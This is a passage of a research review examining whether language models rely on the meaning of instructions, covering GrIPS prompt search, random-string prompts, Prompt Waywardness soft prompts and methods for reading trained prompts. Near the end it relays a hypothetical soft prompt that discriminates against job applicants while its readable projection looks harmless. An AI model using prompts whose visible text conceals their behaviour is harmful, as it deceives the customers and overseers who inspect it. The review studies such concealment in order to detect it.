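The instructions to the workers said that each paragraph contained a yes-no question and that correct answers earned extra money. When an item consisted of two sentences and an irrelevant complaint about Middle English, workers therefore had good reason to look for the question, and the quoted sentence with a question mark was the obvious candidate. The OpenAI models got a similar hint in their system message, but T0++ and Flan-T5 got only the item. The workers' instructions may partly explain why people's performance stayed steady with irrelevant templates.

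Some workers may also have seen inference tasks before, since researchers often use Mechanical Turk to label language data. Webson and colleagues ran a pilot comparing 29 people who had never done such work with 67 unscreened workers. The newcomers did better with instructive templates and much worse with misleading ones, so experience probably made the main sample follow instructions less literally. The researchers called the pilot inconclusive and did not screen the main sample.

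A second pilot shows how quickly people revise their idea of what an experimenter wants. Webson and colleagues gave undergraduates 32 pairs each, always in the same template. Some students were told after every answer whether it was right, and the others got no feedback. Answers were scored as inference judgments, whatever the template asked. Only eight students got feedback, so the results are largely anecdotal.

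The student given a proper instruction got everything right. Students given the irrelevant sentence about zoning did almost as well, and feedback made almost no difference for them. With the question "Can the above be paraphrased as…?", a student without feedback judged whether the sentences were paraphrases, while a student with feedback soon switched to judging inference. The grammar question confused students more. With feedback, one student worked out the real task and another never settled on one. Without feedback, students noticed that nearly every sentence was grammatical and began to doubt the question, and one decided that "maybe grammar also encompasses the validity of the statement based on the text".

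People stop following an instruction literally once it seems pointless, sometimes without being corrected. In the main experiment, each participant saw only one test item, so they had no chance to become suspicious. This makes the comparison with zero-shot models fair, because a zero-shot model also handles each item independently. But it also makes the human results weak evidence about models trained on labelled examples. If students stop following a paraphrase instruction after a few corrections, it is not strange for a model to do the same after 16 examples.

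### One guessable task and four old models

The underlying task was always inference, which may be unusually easy to guess from the input. Webson and colleagues argue that this strengthens their result for misleading instructions, because if people answer a question about grammar when the input strongly suggests inference, they should follow instructions at least as well when the input is less suggestive. That seems right, but the same fact weakens the result for irrelevant instructions. Given those, people would presumably fail at a task they couldn't guess from the input, such as translating a lone sentence into French. If a model succeeded, its success would need another explanation, such as having seen the task in training.

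There is some other evidence about people. Webson and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Jang, Ye and Seo in which the models OPT and InstructGPT did far worse than 13-year-olds at following negated instructions. Three later papers don't give people irrelevant or misleading instructions, but they do suggest caution about human baselines:

- In *Linguistic traces of stochastic empathy in language models* (2024), 91 of 451 online participants, about 20%, failed a check on whether they could recall their task instructions. The study excluded them.
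- *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025) repeated a comprehension test on which people had beaten models. People did well when they could look back at the text, but when the test made rereading harder, their accuracy fell below that of GPT-4 and Falcon-180B-chat.
- *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared people with 46 open-weight models on everyday reasoning problems and found similar inconsistencies in both when only the context or framing changed. Because people's accuracy was fairly low, the researchers tested a second group of 70 to see whether inattention was to blame.

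The models are the most dated part of the comparison. GPT-4, the newest of the four, came closest to people on misleading templates, with a median of 30.0% against their 26.8%. Webson and colleagues suggest that more pretraining, better tuning data or training on human feedback may have narrowed the gap, but OpenAI has disclosed too little for them to say which. Later tests of conflicting instructions, such as *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026), still score models on inputs where following the instruction and doing the usual task give different answers. *Too Big to Fool* (2024) told models to choose a wrong option on multiple-choice questions, and every model's accuracy fell, as expected if they were at least partly complying. The claim that models do the usual task regardless of the instruction was therefore too broad even for the models of 2023 and 2024.

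## Can an incoherent instruction raise accuracy?

Webson and Pavlick's irrelevant and misleading templates were fluent English and weren't expected to beat a proper question. *GRIPS* (Prasad, Hase and colleagues, 2022) used a program to search for better instructions by cutting up sensible ones, rearranging the pieces at random and keeping whatever scored best. Accuracy went up, even though some of the resulting instructions made little sense to a person.

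The effect is real but smaller than it sounds. The program chose each instruction using 100 labelled items, and two of the three main models still did no better than a rule that always gives the most common answer. Later experiments similarly found that random strings can help when they are selected for their scores, but usually hurt otherwise.

### How the search works

GrIPS stands for Gradient-free Instructional Prompt Search. It edits the text of an instruction and leaves the model's weights alone, so researchers can use it on models that they can reach only through a company's interface. It starts from a task definition in Natural Instructions and repeats these steps:

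1. A parser splits each sentence of the instruction into phrases.
2. The program makes five copies and applies one random edit to each. It deletes a phrase, swaps two phrases, replaces a phrase with a machine-written paraphrase, or puts back a phrase that it deleted in an earlier round.
3. The model labels 100 items with each edited copy, and the program computes a score for each copy from those labels.
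4. If the best copy beats the current instruction, it becomes the new current instruction. Otherwise the program tries five more edits of the old one.
5. The search ends when the score has stalled for two rounds, or after ten rounds in all.

A run therefore tries at most 50 edited instructions. The procedure neither checks whether an instruction still makes sense nor rewards it for making less sense.

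The score has two parts:

score = balanced accuracy + 10 × H, where H = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

Balanced accuracy is the accuracy on each label's items, averaged over the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. H is the entropy of the model's answers, and p(y) is the share of the 100 items that the model labels y. Entropy is zero if the model always gives the same label and highest if it uses all labels equally often.

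Suppose a model answers "yes" to all 100 items. It gets every "yes" item right and every "no" item wrong, so its balanced accuracy is 50, its entropy is 0 and its score is 50. Now suppose an edit makes it answer "yes" to a random half of the items and "no" to the rest. Balanced accuracy is still about 50, but entropy rises to 0.693 (using natural logarithms), so the score rises to 56.9 even though the model is no better at the task. An edit that produced an even split but lowered balanced accuracy to 44 would still score 50.9 and replace the original.

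Prasad and colleagues added the entropy term to break ties and to keep the search from getting stuck on instructions that produce skewed answers. Without the term, GPT-2 XL's accuracy on new items after the search was 1.48 points lower. But with it, the search selects instructions partly for how well they correct a model's preference for one label, which is different from how well they explain the task.

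### Gains over a low starting point

The main test covered eight tasks with two possible answers each, such as judging whether a tweet is positive or whether a question is grammatical. Prasad and colleagues gave the models no worked examples and did not update their weights. For each task, they tested each final instruction on 300 items that the search had not used. The sizes of the InstructGPT models, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, are estimates.

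| Model | Instruction-tuned | Before search | After search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5B | no | 49.54 | 58.90 | 9.36 |
| InstructGPT babbage, about 1.3B | yes | 55.80 | 60.09 | 4.29 |
| InstructGPT curie, about 6.7B | yes | 63.71 | 66.07 | 2.36 |
| Always giving the majority label | – | 59.83 | – | – |

All three gains are statistically significant. However, GPT-2 XL still scored about a point below the majority-label baseline, and babbage scored only 0.26 points above it, with a 95 per cent interval of ±3.7 points. Only curie clearly beat the baseline, and it had already done so with the original instructions.

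The baseline is above 50% because four of the tasks have very uneven labels, with more than 90% of items in the full data sharing one label. Prasad and colleagues balanced the test sets as far as they could, but the average of 59.83 implies that about 70% of the test items in those four tasks still had the same label. On such a set, a model that always gives the less common label scores 30%, one that guesses at random scores 50%, and one that always gives the more common label scores 70%. A model can therefore gain 20 points by switching from always giving the less common label to guessing at random.

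GPT-2 XL may still have gained something useful from its new instructions. The search rewarded balanced accuracy and an even mix of answers, which discouraged the baseline's strategy. But a model that starts at 49.54% on two-way questions can improve a good deal just by giving a better mix of labels, and average accuracy doesn't separate that from an improved ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

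Other models without instruction tuning followed the same pattern on smaller test sets of 100 items per task. Eight of them, with 1 to 30 billion parameters, scored 46–50% before the search and 53–55% after it. The largest, OPT with 30 billion parameters, scored barely higher than models a tenth of its size. FLAN-T5, an instruction-tuned model with 3 billion parameters, went from 71.25% to 74.33%, but its training had included Natural Instructions and possibly the test items.

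The size of the gain also depended on how much labelled data the search could use. With babbage, the search added 4.27 points when it scored candidates on 100 items but only 1 point when it scored them on 20. For GPT-2 XL, gains were largest on the tasks where the scores of the first few edits varied most, with a correlation of 0.94 over the eight tasks. For curie, the correlation was 0.51 and not significant. The effect of labelled data and the GPT-2 XL correlation both fit a simple explanation, that random edits raise or lower accuracy and the search uses labelled items to find the ones that raise it.

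### What was left in the garbled instructions

The most striking example is Task 195, in which the model classifies tweets as positive or negative. The search with GPT-2 XL reduced the instruction to "In this task, you are given a text from tweets . There." With curie, it produced "in this task, you are given a text from tweets . In this task." Neither version mentions sentiment, names the two answers or includes a request, yet both worked better than the original.

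In Task 021, the model must judge whether a question is free of grammatical and logical errors. The edited instruction for GPT-2 XL ends with "should be indicated as 'no' is logically correct if the semantic makes sense." Prasad and colleagues call this edit "actively misleading" because they read it as an instruction to answer "no" when the question is correct. But the edited instruction, as they print it, still opens with the original rule, almost word for word, to label a question "yes" if it has no errors and "no" otherwise. The nonsense comes only in the later sentences that explain what "correct" means, so a patient reader could still do the task.

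The same is true of most of curie's instructions. For a task about toxic text, the search deleted the definition of toxicity but kept the request to choose the less toxic of two passages. For a task about whether a sentence contains enough information to answer a question, it deleted the condition for answering "Yes" and left "enough to answer the question, otherwise label 'No'", from which the missing half is easy to guess. Of curie's eight edited instructions, only the one about tweets no longer describes its task. Across the study, 68.5% of the edited instructions were shorter than the originals, and 87.5% kept some label information.

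The model could still do the tweet task without the label information that the search deleted because Prasad and colleagues, as they explain in an appendix, used rank classification to get its answers. The model could answer only "positive" or "negative", whatever its instruction. Even without an instruction, a language model will tend to assign "positive" a higher probability after a cheerful tweet than after an angry one, so the two permitted answers were enough to define the task.

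The answer options "yes" and "no" reveal much less about the task. A question with those options could test grammar, logic or general knowledge, and curie's edited instructions for such tasks kept most of the rule.

A second result in the paper supports this reading. Prasad and colleagues rewrote the instructions by hand, following published guidelines, one of which recommends repeating the permitted answers after each input. Repeating them lowered curie's accuracy from 57.87% to 55.37%. They suggest that this guideline helps when a model has to write out its answer, as the model did for the researchers who proposed the guideline, but not when the tester only compares the probabilities of the labels. Someone who gave the garbled tweet instruction to a chatbot would probably get a reply to the tweet, or a question about what to do with it.

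### A sensible instruction was worth more than the search

Prasad and colleagues also ran the search starting from a generic text instead of each task definition. The text named the permitted labels and gave no other information. For a yes/no task, the instruction was to "Read and understand the task carefully, and appropriately answer 'yes' or 'no'." This allows a direct comparison between fluent English instructions with and without a task description. The figures are accuracies on the 100-item test sets.

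| Model | Task-specific, before search | Task-specific, after | Generic, before search | Generic, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 48.38 | 53.68 | 51.87 | 54.29 |
| InstructGPT babbage | 55.37 | 57.79 | 52.37 | 54.41 |
| InstructGPT curie | 57.25 | 59.37 | 53.75 | 55.96 |

The two instruction-tuned models scored higher when the instruction described the task than when it was generic text, by 3 points for babbage and 3.5 for curie. The search raised their scores by 2 to 2.5 points from either starting point. Even after the search had improved the generic text, both models scored lower with it than with the unedited task definition. GPT-2 XL, which has no instruction tuning, did better with the generic text.

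These differences are too small to be conclusive. The eight test sets contain 800 items, so chance could shift the gap between two scores by about 5 points either way, if the scores are treated as independent. (Scores on these 100-item sets are also not comparable with those from the main test. With the same original instructions, curie scored 57.25% on them and 63.71% on the larger sets.) But babbage and curie show the same pattern both before and after the search, and the contrast with GPT-2 XL is what we would expect if instruction tuning makes models use the content of a task description. Prasad and colleagues conclude that these models can respond sensibly to the meaning of instructions "to some extent".

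The study doesn't test whether incoherence itself helps. A test would compare each garbled instruction with a fluent rewrite that keeps and omits the same information. If the fluent version did as well, the benefit would come from the deletions. The closest comparison in the paper is with instructions rewritten by hand, which were clear but raised curie's accuracy by only 0.6 points on the smaller test sets, against 2.1 for the search. That comparison is uneven because the search could check its edits against 100 labelled items, while the human editors worked from guidelines.

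### Prompts that machines found

Researchers had found effective gibberish prompts before GrIPS. AutoPrompt (Shin and colleagues, 2020) edits the words of a prompt using gradients, which measure how small changes inside the model would affect its output. In *RLPrompt*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022) avoided gradients by training a small network to write the prompt through trial and reward. They wanted prompts made of real words because continuous prompts, which are made of numbers, are hard to interpret and don't carry over to other models.

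Their network picks two or five tokens, one after another. RoBERTa-large, which has about 355 million parameters and no instruction tuning, then receives the input, the chosen tokens and a blank. For a review, its answer is whichever of two words, such as "great" and "terrible", is more probable in the blank. The network's reward depends on the gap between labels, which is the correct label's probability minus that of the most probable wrong label. If "great" is correct and gets 0.5 while "terrible" gets 0.3, the gap is 0.2, and if the probabilities are swapped, it is −0.2. The reward for a correct answer is also multiplied by a large number. RoBERTa's weights stay fixed, and the search uses 16 labelled examples per class, plus another 16 per class for validation.

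The five-token prompts beat handwritten prompts and written instructions on all seven of the main datasets, which cover sentiment and news topics. They also beat worked examples in the prompt on all but one dataset, and fine-tuning on all but two. Many of the five-token prompts were ungrammatical gibberish. Prompts found for one model kept much of their effect on others, which suggests that they rely on something different models have in common.

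However, this is weak evidence about instructions. RoBERTa-large had never been trained to follow them, and a few tokens in front of a blank are closer to a cue than to a request. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens also allows about 3 × 10²³ five-token strings, and it would be surprising if none of them beat a phrase that a person thought of. Deng and colleagues also had to design their reward so that the network would not converge on strings that make one label highly probable for every input. As with GrIPS, part of a short prompt's effect in this kind of test is to shift the balance between labels.

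A string that is gibberish to a reader can still contain relevant words. *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (Wang, Hu and Bing, 2025) cites a machine-found prompt for classifying news, "StaffAreaFocusHardware Advisory". Several of its words could be headings on a news site.

Wang and colleagues start with meaningful prompts and remove tokens from them. One is a well-known request to work a problem out step by step and be sure of the right answer. With this prompt, InstructGPT, an instruction-tuned model, scored 81.5% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems. Pruning shortened the prompt to "Let's work out step by step sure we right answer", and the score rose to 86.7% with no change to the model's weights. This is perhaps the clearest case of a damaged instruction beating an intact one, but the damage is superficial. The pruning removed words such as "this", "to be" and "have the", and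 the request is still easy to understand.

In most of their experiments, Wang and colleagues pruned worked examples, not instructions. They tested models with and without instruction tuning and report that the pruned text matches or beats the best automatic methods for improving prompts. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a greedy search that removed tokens in different random orders produced prompts that varied greatly in quality. Random pruning seldom beat a simple systematic search, and as the prompts grew longer, its success rate relative to the evolutionary search they recommend fell towards zero. If broken grammar helped in itself, random pruning should have worked nearly as well as a search.

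### Random strings, before and after selection

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Strings from the Library of Babel*, tested random strings before and after selecting the best, which separates the two effects. Each string goes between the input and the answer, where a person might write "Answer:", rather than replacing an instruction. In one illustration, "!@#?&" separates "This is a good movie." from "positive". The prompt contains one worked example and no description of the task.

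For each of nine classification datasets, they drew 160 strings of random tokens, scored each on 64 labelled items, and tested the best one on other items. They also tested unselected random strings. They did not change any model's weights. The table gives average accuracy over the nine datasets, in per cent.

| Model | Instruction-tuned | "Answer:" | Random string, unselected | Best of 160 random strings |
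|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, 0.8B | no | 50.5 | 46.9 | 62.3 |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5B | no | 50.3 | 45.1 | 61.5 |
| Mistral 7B | no | 69.4 | 60.8 | 75.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | no | 68.8 | 60.7 | 75.1 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | yes | 74.0 | 73.3 | 75.3 |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | yes | 65.0 | 61.0 | 66.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | yes | 79.2 | 76.3 | 81.9 |

With every model, an unselected random string did worse than "Answer:", but the best of 160 did better. The strings came from the same vocabulary in both cases, so the improvement came from the selection. The best string beat "Answer:" by 6 to 12 points for the models without instruction tuning, and by 1 to 3 points for the three instruction-tuned models.

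Lu and colleagues also say that a random string has a better than 40% chance of beating "Answer:". That average covers four models on one dataset of news topics, and it includes strings that a language model wrote. For strings of random tokens, the chance ranged from 71% with GPT-2 XL to 21% with Llama 2 Chat, the only instruction-tuned model of the four. GPT-2 XL scored 46.5% with "Answer:" and 57.0% with an unselected random string, so the average partly reflects a weak baseline. Wang and colleagues found that good random prompts were rare, but they compared them with prompts that a search had already improved.

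The selected strings are also specific to their task. The best one for judging customer reviews with GPT-2 XL was the word "learnt", which gave 93.8% accuracy on the 64 selection items. On film reviews the same word gave 48.4%, about chance, while "Answer:" gave 81.2% on both tasks.

The gain from selecting random strings is less convincing in Lu and colleagues' test on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They used Mistral 7B without instruction tuning and put five worked examples in the prompt. The best random strings averaged 47.3% over four runs, compared with 38.3% for "Let's think step by step". But they describe selecting and evaluating the strings on a subset of the test data, and the scores are all multiples of 1/64, so they apparently used the same 64 problems for both. If 160 strings all had a true accuracy of 38% and their errors were independent, the luckiest would score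 about 54% on 64 problems, so luck could explain the whole gap. The average random string is a safer comparison. It scored 37.8%, which suggests that "Let's think step by step" added almost nothing once the prompt contained five worked examples.

### Placeholder text and deliberate gibberish

In 2025 a prompt with no selected words and no remaining instruction seemed to produce a large gain. While studying how reinforcement learning improves mathematical reasoning, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) noticed in *Spurious Rewards* that a prompt irrelevant to the task could give a model a high score before any such training. The team's blog post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, describes the prompt as the dummy text that the typesetting program LaTeX produces to fill a page, with a slot for the question. With this prompt, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics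 problems, was 19.4% higher than with Qwen's default prompt. The dummy text also beat the two other established prompts that the team tried. If the 19.4% is in percentage points, like other figures in their work, accuracy rose from about 49% to about 69%.

The model has 7 billion parameters and was trained heavily on mathematics but not instruction-tuned. More importantly, the prompt still contained the question. A mathematics problem makes the task clear by itself, so the surrounding text could affect only how the model solved it, and this model's accuracy depends heavily on its method. Shao and colleagues found that it often reasons by writing Python code, although it can't run the code. With the default prompt, 60.9% of its answers that contained code were correct, compared with 28.0% of the others. Adding "Let's solve this using Python." raised its accuracy by 15 points. The dummy text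 may likewise have moved the model away from a less successful way of answering, though this is a conjecture.

A weak default prompt would also make the gain look larger than it is. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores reported in a group of reinforcement-learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results for the same models, and tried to identify the evaluation problems behind any differences. Until someone tests many samples of dummy text on several instruction-tuned models, this remains a finding about one prompt that Shao and colleagues happened to find and one model that they describe as very sensitive to prompts.

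According to *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025), several studies have similarly found that long meaningless sequences after a sentence can improve performance on certain tasks, but there is little systematic explanation of why. The paper also cites work in which single odd tokens caused misunderstandings and refusals. Because the sequences accompany a meaningful request, these findings show that a model can tolerate or even benefit from extra text, but not whether it needs the request.

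*Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) studies a different kind of gibberish, made by using a search to turn ordinary instructions into strings that look garbled to people but that models treat as equivalent. The researchers fine-tuned three models, with 8, 9 and 70 billion parameters, on garbled versions of a small instruction dataset. The models' responses won 49.8%, 47.1% and 52.2% of comparisons against those of the same models tuned on the original instructions, where 50% would be a tie. The paper argues that models filter out the irrelevant tokens and infer the meaning from the relevant ones. If so, the garbled strings work because they still carry the instruction's content, and a model that handles them well is using that content.

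Prompts designed to be gibberish may still contain a readable instruction. *Spurious Prompts* (2026) sets rules for generating candidate system prompts, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before the user's message. The rules require 65% to 80% of the tokens to be invented words or symbols, and they forbid phrases such as "correct answer". But each prompt must tell the assistant to answer the user's question directly.

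## Does "Prompt Waywardness" show that the text of a prompt does not matter?

People who cite GrIPS as evidence that models don't need meaningful instructions often also cite *Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, 2021). It reports a prompt that read as a request to combine two facts, yet the model given that prompt sorted news articles by topic with 89.2% accuracy. This sounds as though the model did the right task despite getting the wrong instruction.

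The prompt in "Prompt Waywardness" was a sequence of trained numbers, and the words given for it were only the closest matches to those numbers in the model's vocabulary. Khashabi and colleagues showed that these words can be a very bad guide to what a trained prompt does. They did not show that the same words, typed in as text, solve anything, so the paper does not show that the text of a prompt doesn't matter.

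### Prompts made of numbers

A language model first converts each token of its input into an embedding, a list of numbers (or vector) that it looks up in a table with one entry per token. The first layer therefore receives a written prompt as a sequence of vectors that all come from this table.

A continuous prompt, also called a soft prompt, bypasses the table. Researchers feed the model a sequence of vectors together with the input and adjust the vectors, but not the model's weights, until the model gives the right answers on labelled examples. The vectors can take values that belong to no word, which makes them more expressive than text, according to *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (2023).

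Each trained vector has as many numbers as a word's embedding, so Khashabi and colleagues match it to the word whose embedding has the largest dot product with it. The dot product multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. Suppose a model's vocabulary had only two words, "cat" with the embedding (1, 0) and "dog" with (0, 1). A trained vector of (0.9, 0.2) has a dot product of 0.9 with "cat" and 0.2 with "dog", so it matches "cat". The vector (0.6, 0.5) also matches "cat", although it is quite different from the first. Repeating this at every position turns a continuous prompt into text, which is called its projection.

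### Training a prompt to read as something else

The waywardness hypothesis is that for any text, some continuous prompt projects to that text and still solves a given task almost as well as the best continuous prompt of the same length. The text may be unrelated to the task or even contradict it.

To find such prompts, Khashabi and colleagues trained the vectors to minimise a sum:

total loss = task loss + γ × distance to the chosen text

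The task loss measures how badly the model does on the labelled examples. The distance is the squared distance between the trained vectors and the embeddings of the chosen text, divided by the number of tokens. The total loss is the task loss plus the distance multiplied by a constant γ, which was 0.01 in the main experiments. A prompt with a task loss of 0.20 and a distance of 10 therefore has a total loss of 0.30. A prompt with a task loss of 0.25 and a distance of 1 has a total loss of 0.26, so training would favour it even though it is slightly worse at the task.

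The main model was GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters and no instruction tuning. Khashabi and colleagues used five classification datasets: film reviews rated on a two-point scale (SST-2) or a five-point scale (SST-5), news topics (AGNews), subjective and objective sentences (Subj), and questions sorted by the type of answer they call for (TREC). They chose 62 target texts, of which 32 were definitions of unrelated tasks from Natural Instructions and 30 were random sentences from the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models.

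Each run started from the exact embeddings of the target text and took 2,000 training steps with eight labelled examples per step. For comparison, the researchers trained prompts of the same length from the same starting points with γ set to zero, which let the vectors move anywhere.

### Accuracy with and without the constraint

The table gives averages over the 62 texts, with three runs for each. Word overlap measures how closely the projection matches the target text, ignoring punctuation, articles and word endings. An overlap of 94% usually means one word is wrong.

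| Dataset | Accuracy, free | Accuracy, constrained | Relative drop | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.4 | 91.9 | 0.6% | 98.1% |
| SST-5 | 50.3 | 49.3 | 2.0% | 94.2% |
| AGNews | 88.1 | 87.3 | 0.8% | 97.4% |
| Subj | 90.5 | 89.2 | 1.5% | 95.9% |
| TREC | 88.0 | 86.0 | 2.3% | 86.1% |

Except on TREC, accuracy fell by 2% or less and the projection stayed within about a word of its target. The prompt from the opening example projected word for word to a Natural Instructions definition that asks for a conclusion drawn from two facts. Another projected to a line of computer code, and with it the model rated film reviews on the five-point scale with 50.5% accuracy, about as well as with the free prompts.

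The hypothesis applies to any text, but these results are averages, and accuracy varied somewhat with the kind of text. On all five datasets, the definitions of other tasks reduced accuracy more than the random sentences did, with average relative drops of 2.2% and 0.6%. Khashabi and colleagues don't explain this difference. Very short texts were also harder to match. On AGNews, the overlap was below 60% for four-token targets, but nearly perfect for targets of 14 tokens or more, with little loss of accuracy.

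When a word did change, the new word was sometimes related to the task. In one film-review prompt, "passive sheep" became "terrible sheep", and accuracy was 53.6% instead of 51.2%. In a news prompt, the word "Category" appeared between the two facts. These are only a few published examples, but they suggest that the nearest words can reflect the task when training doesn't prevent it.

Khashabi and colleagues also wrote five accurate definitions for each task and trained prompts to project to those. The average drop was about 1.5%, the same as for irrelevant texts, but the difference varied by dataset. Accurate definitions led to a smaller drop than irrelevant texts on TREC (0.5% against 2.3%) and a larger one on Subj (4.1% against 1.5%).

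All the prompts in this comparison had already been trained on thousands of labelled examples of the task, so a definition could add little. The comparison therefore does not show that an accurate definition is no better than an irrelevant sentence. Webson and Pavlick's results for fine-tuned models have the same limitation.

The constraint reduced accuracy less in larger models. On SST-2, with random sentences as targets, accuracy fell by 1.2% for the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters), 0.5–0.7% for the two middle sizes, and 0.2% for GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion). This trend comes from one dataset and one model family.

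### Why the reading and the behaviour come apart

A vocabulary contains a limited number of words, but the space around their embeddings contains infinitely many vectors, and each vector projects to the closest word. Suppose the word nearest to "cat" is 2 units away in ordinary distance. Every vector less than 1 unit from "cat" is then closer to "cat" than to any other word, so it projects to "cat". Khashabi and colleagues prove that this holds for any measure of distance. The dot product isn't a distance, but a vector that projects to "cat" by a clear margin will still do so after a small enough change.

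Khashabi and colleagues offer an explanation for why vectors that read the same can make a model do such different things. The prompt enters before the first layer, so every later layer can build on a small difference at the input, and deeper networks can do more with such differences. The results for larger GPT-2 models fit this explanation, but those models are wider as well as deeper, so the comparison doesn't isolate depth.

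Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2025), in *Wayward Concepts in Multimodal Models*, found the same thing in models that handle images. They trained 4,800 embeddings, starting from various words, to make three models generate, detect or classify 40 kinds of object. One trained embedding was still closest to "cat", but the image generator Stable Diffusion drew a vase from it. Embeddings that started near an unrelated word worked about as well as those that started near a related one. Trabucco and colleagues compare the small shifts to adversarial attacks, tiny changes to an input that make a model go wrong. Each shift worked only with the model and starting word used to train it.

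### The text on its own

If a trained prompt's vectors exactly matched the embeddings of its target text, the prompt would be that text. A very large γ pushes the prompt towards this point, and Khashabi and colleagues note that accuracy then becomes poor. The prompt therefore solves the task through the small difference between its vectors and the embeddings of the words, and this difference disappears when someone types the words into a chatbot.

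"Prompt Waywardness" doesn't report how well GPT-2 sorts news when it receives the sentence about two facts as ordinary text, which would be the relevant test of whether a prompt's text matters. Every run started from exactly that text, and training then had to produce the accuracy.

Later evidence on what the nearest words can do by themselves is limited. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (Patel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states that feeding the nearest words back to the model loses all the improvement from a trained prompt. In the paper's own experiment with T5-small, a model without instruction tuning, the best continuous prompt scored 62% on yes/no questions. A method that kept the prompt to real words throughout scored 38%, the same as no prompt. But the two scores add up to 100%, so the model may have answered "yes" to everything in one case and "no" to everything in the other.

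Even a direct test of the irrelevant texts on GPT-2 would be weak evidence about instruction-tuned models. In Prasad and colleagues' experiments, GPT-2 XL scored near chance even with sensible instructions, so a bad instruction could hardly lower its accuracy. Khashabi and colleagues themselves warn that continuous and written prompts are quite different, and that results for one may not transfer to the other.

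### Better ways to read a trained prompt

Khashabi and colleagues were worried that the words nearest to a continuous prompt could hide what it does. They imagine a company that sells such a prompt for ranking job applicants. The prompt discriminates against a minority, but its nearest words are a harmless description of the task, and the company shows those words to its customers. The customers would need a more reliable way of reading the prompt to detect the discrimination.

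Later researchers have mostly accepted that the nearest words are an unreliable guide to a continuous prompt's meaning. Bailey (2023), in *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature*, adds that continuous prompts lie in different regions of the embedding space from natural language, so comparing them with words may mislead. More recently, researchers have tried other ways to find the meaning, usually by having the model describe the prompt.

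Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, trained prompts for two instruction-tuned Llama models (7 and 8 billion parameters) while keeping the models' weights frozen. They ran the model on a trained prompt and copied the model's internal activity at one layer into a second run. The text for the second run listed descriptions of other tasks and ended with placeholders for the copied activity, so that the model would continue with a description of the new task. For a prompt trained to classify news, the model produced "World, Technology, Business, Sports, and Politics", which includes all four correct categories. The descriptions became more accurate as the prompts got better at their tasks.

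Ramati and colleagues also applied the method to prompts they had trained on SNLI, an inference dataset in which certain words appear misleadingly often with certain answers. When one of these words appeared in the model's description of a prompt, the model also tended to overuse the corresponding answer with that prompt.

The method depends heavily on which layers one copies from and to. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, found that most choices produced nonsense, and they had to search 1,024 combinations to find the one whose output best matched known task descriptions. Someone inspecting an unfamiliar prompt would have no such description to compare against.

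Kongsomjit and colleagues instead trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to translate continuous prompts into text, using tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions. They then gave the translations to the original model as ordinary prompts for tasks that the translator had not been trained on. The model scored 22 with the translations and about 70 with the continuous prompts on ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

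The translations therefore kept only about 32% of the performance, but the correct task definitions did only a little better as prompts. Most of what the trained vectors contributed was apparently not in the definitions. It may have been the format and style of the answers, which the vectors could have encoded from the 450 examples per task. Some translations were wrong, including one that described rating film reviews as sorting sentences into invitations, retweets and information.

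A model's own descriptions can also work as prompts for finding objects in images. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), researchers trained one to three vectors per type of image for an instruction-tuned vision-language model with 8 billion parameters, then asked the model to describe the objects it was detecting. They condensed the descriptions into one instruction, which, without the vectors, did about as well as prompts from the best dedicated search method they tested. However, the model had the training images as input when it wrote the descriptions, so some of their content may have come from the images rather than the vectors.

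Replacing a trained vector with text also kept much of its effect when the vector controlled the style of a response. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained a vector for one new word at a time for Gemma-3-4B-IT, an instruction-tuned model with 4 billion parameters. They put each word in requests such as "Give me a … answer", paired with responses that were, for example, very short or flattering. Across seven such styles, the new words moved the model 92% of the way from its usual behaviour to the style of the training responses. The researchers then questioned the model about each word, had a larger model summarise its answers, and replaced the word with the summary. The summaries moved the model 83% of the way.

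Single words did much worse, at 39% for the best synonym the model suggested. One surprising synonym was "lack", which Gemma suggested for a new word that meant "in one sentence". Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8 and also shortened responses from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. Unlike the sentences in *Prompt Waywardness*, "lack" had its effect as ordinary text, so it is better evidence that a written prompt can affect a model in ways a reader wouldn't expect.

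How easily a model can describe a trained prompt may depend on where the prompt's vectors are placed during training. In a small preliminary experiment with the same Gemma model, *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026) compared vectors placed in front of the user's message with vectors placed inside a phrase such as "Be …". Both learned to imitate the instruction "Be concise." The model gave muddled descriptions of the vectors in front of the message, whose nearest words included "London" and a Korean verb form, but when asked about the vectors inside the phrase, it answered "Be concise."

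These studies trained their prompts to do a task or produce a style, but did not also train them to be close to a misleading text. So it is still unclear whether a model could correctly describe the job-applicant prompt that worried Khashabi and colleagues.

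## Which parts of a task definition do models use?

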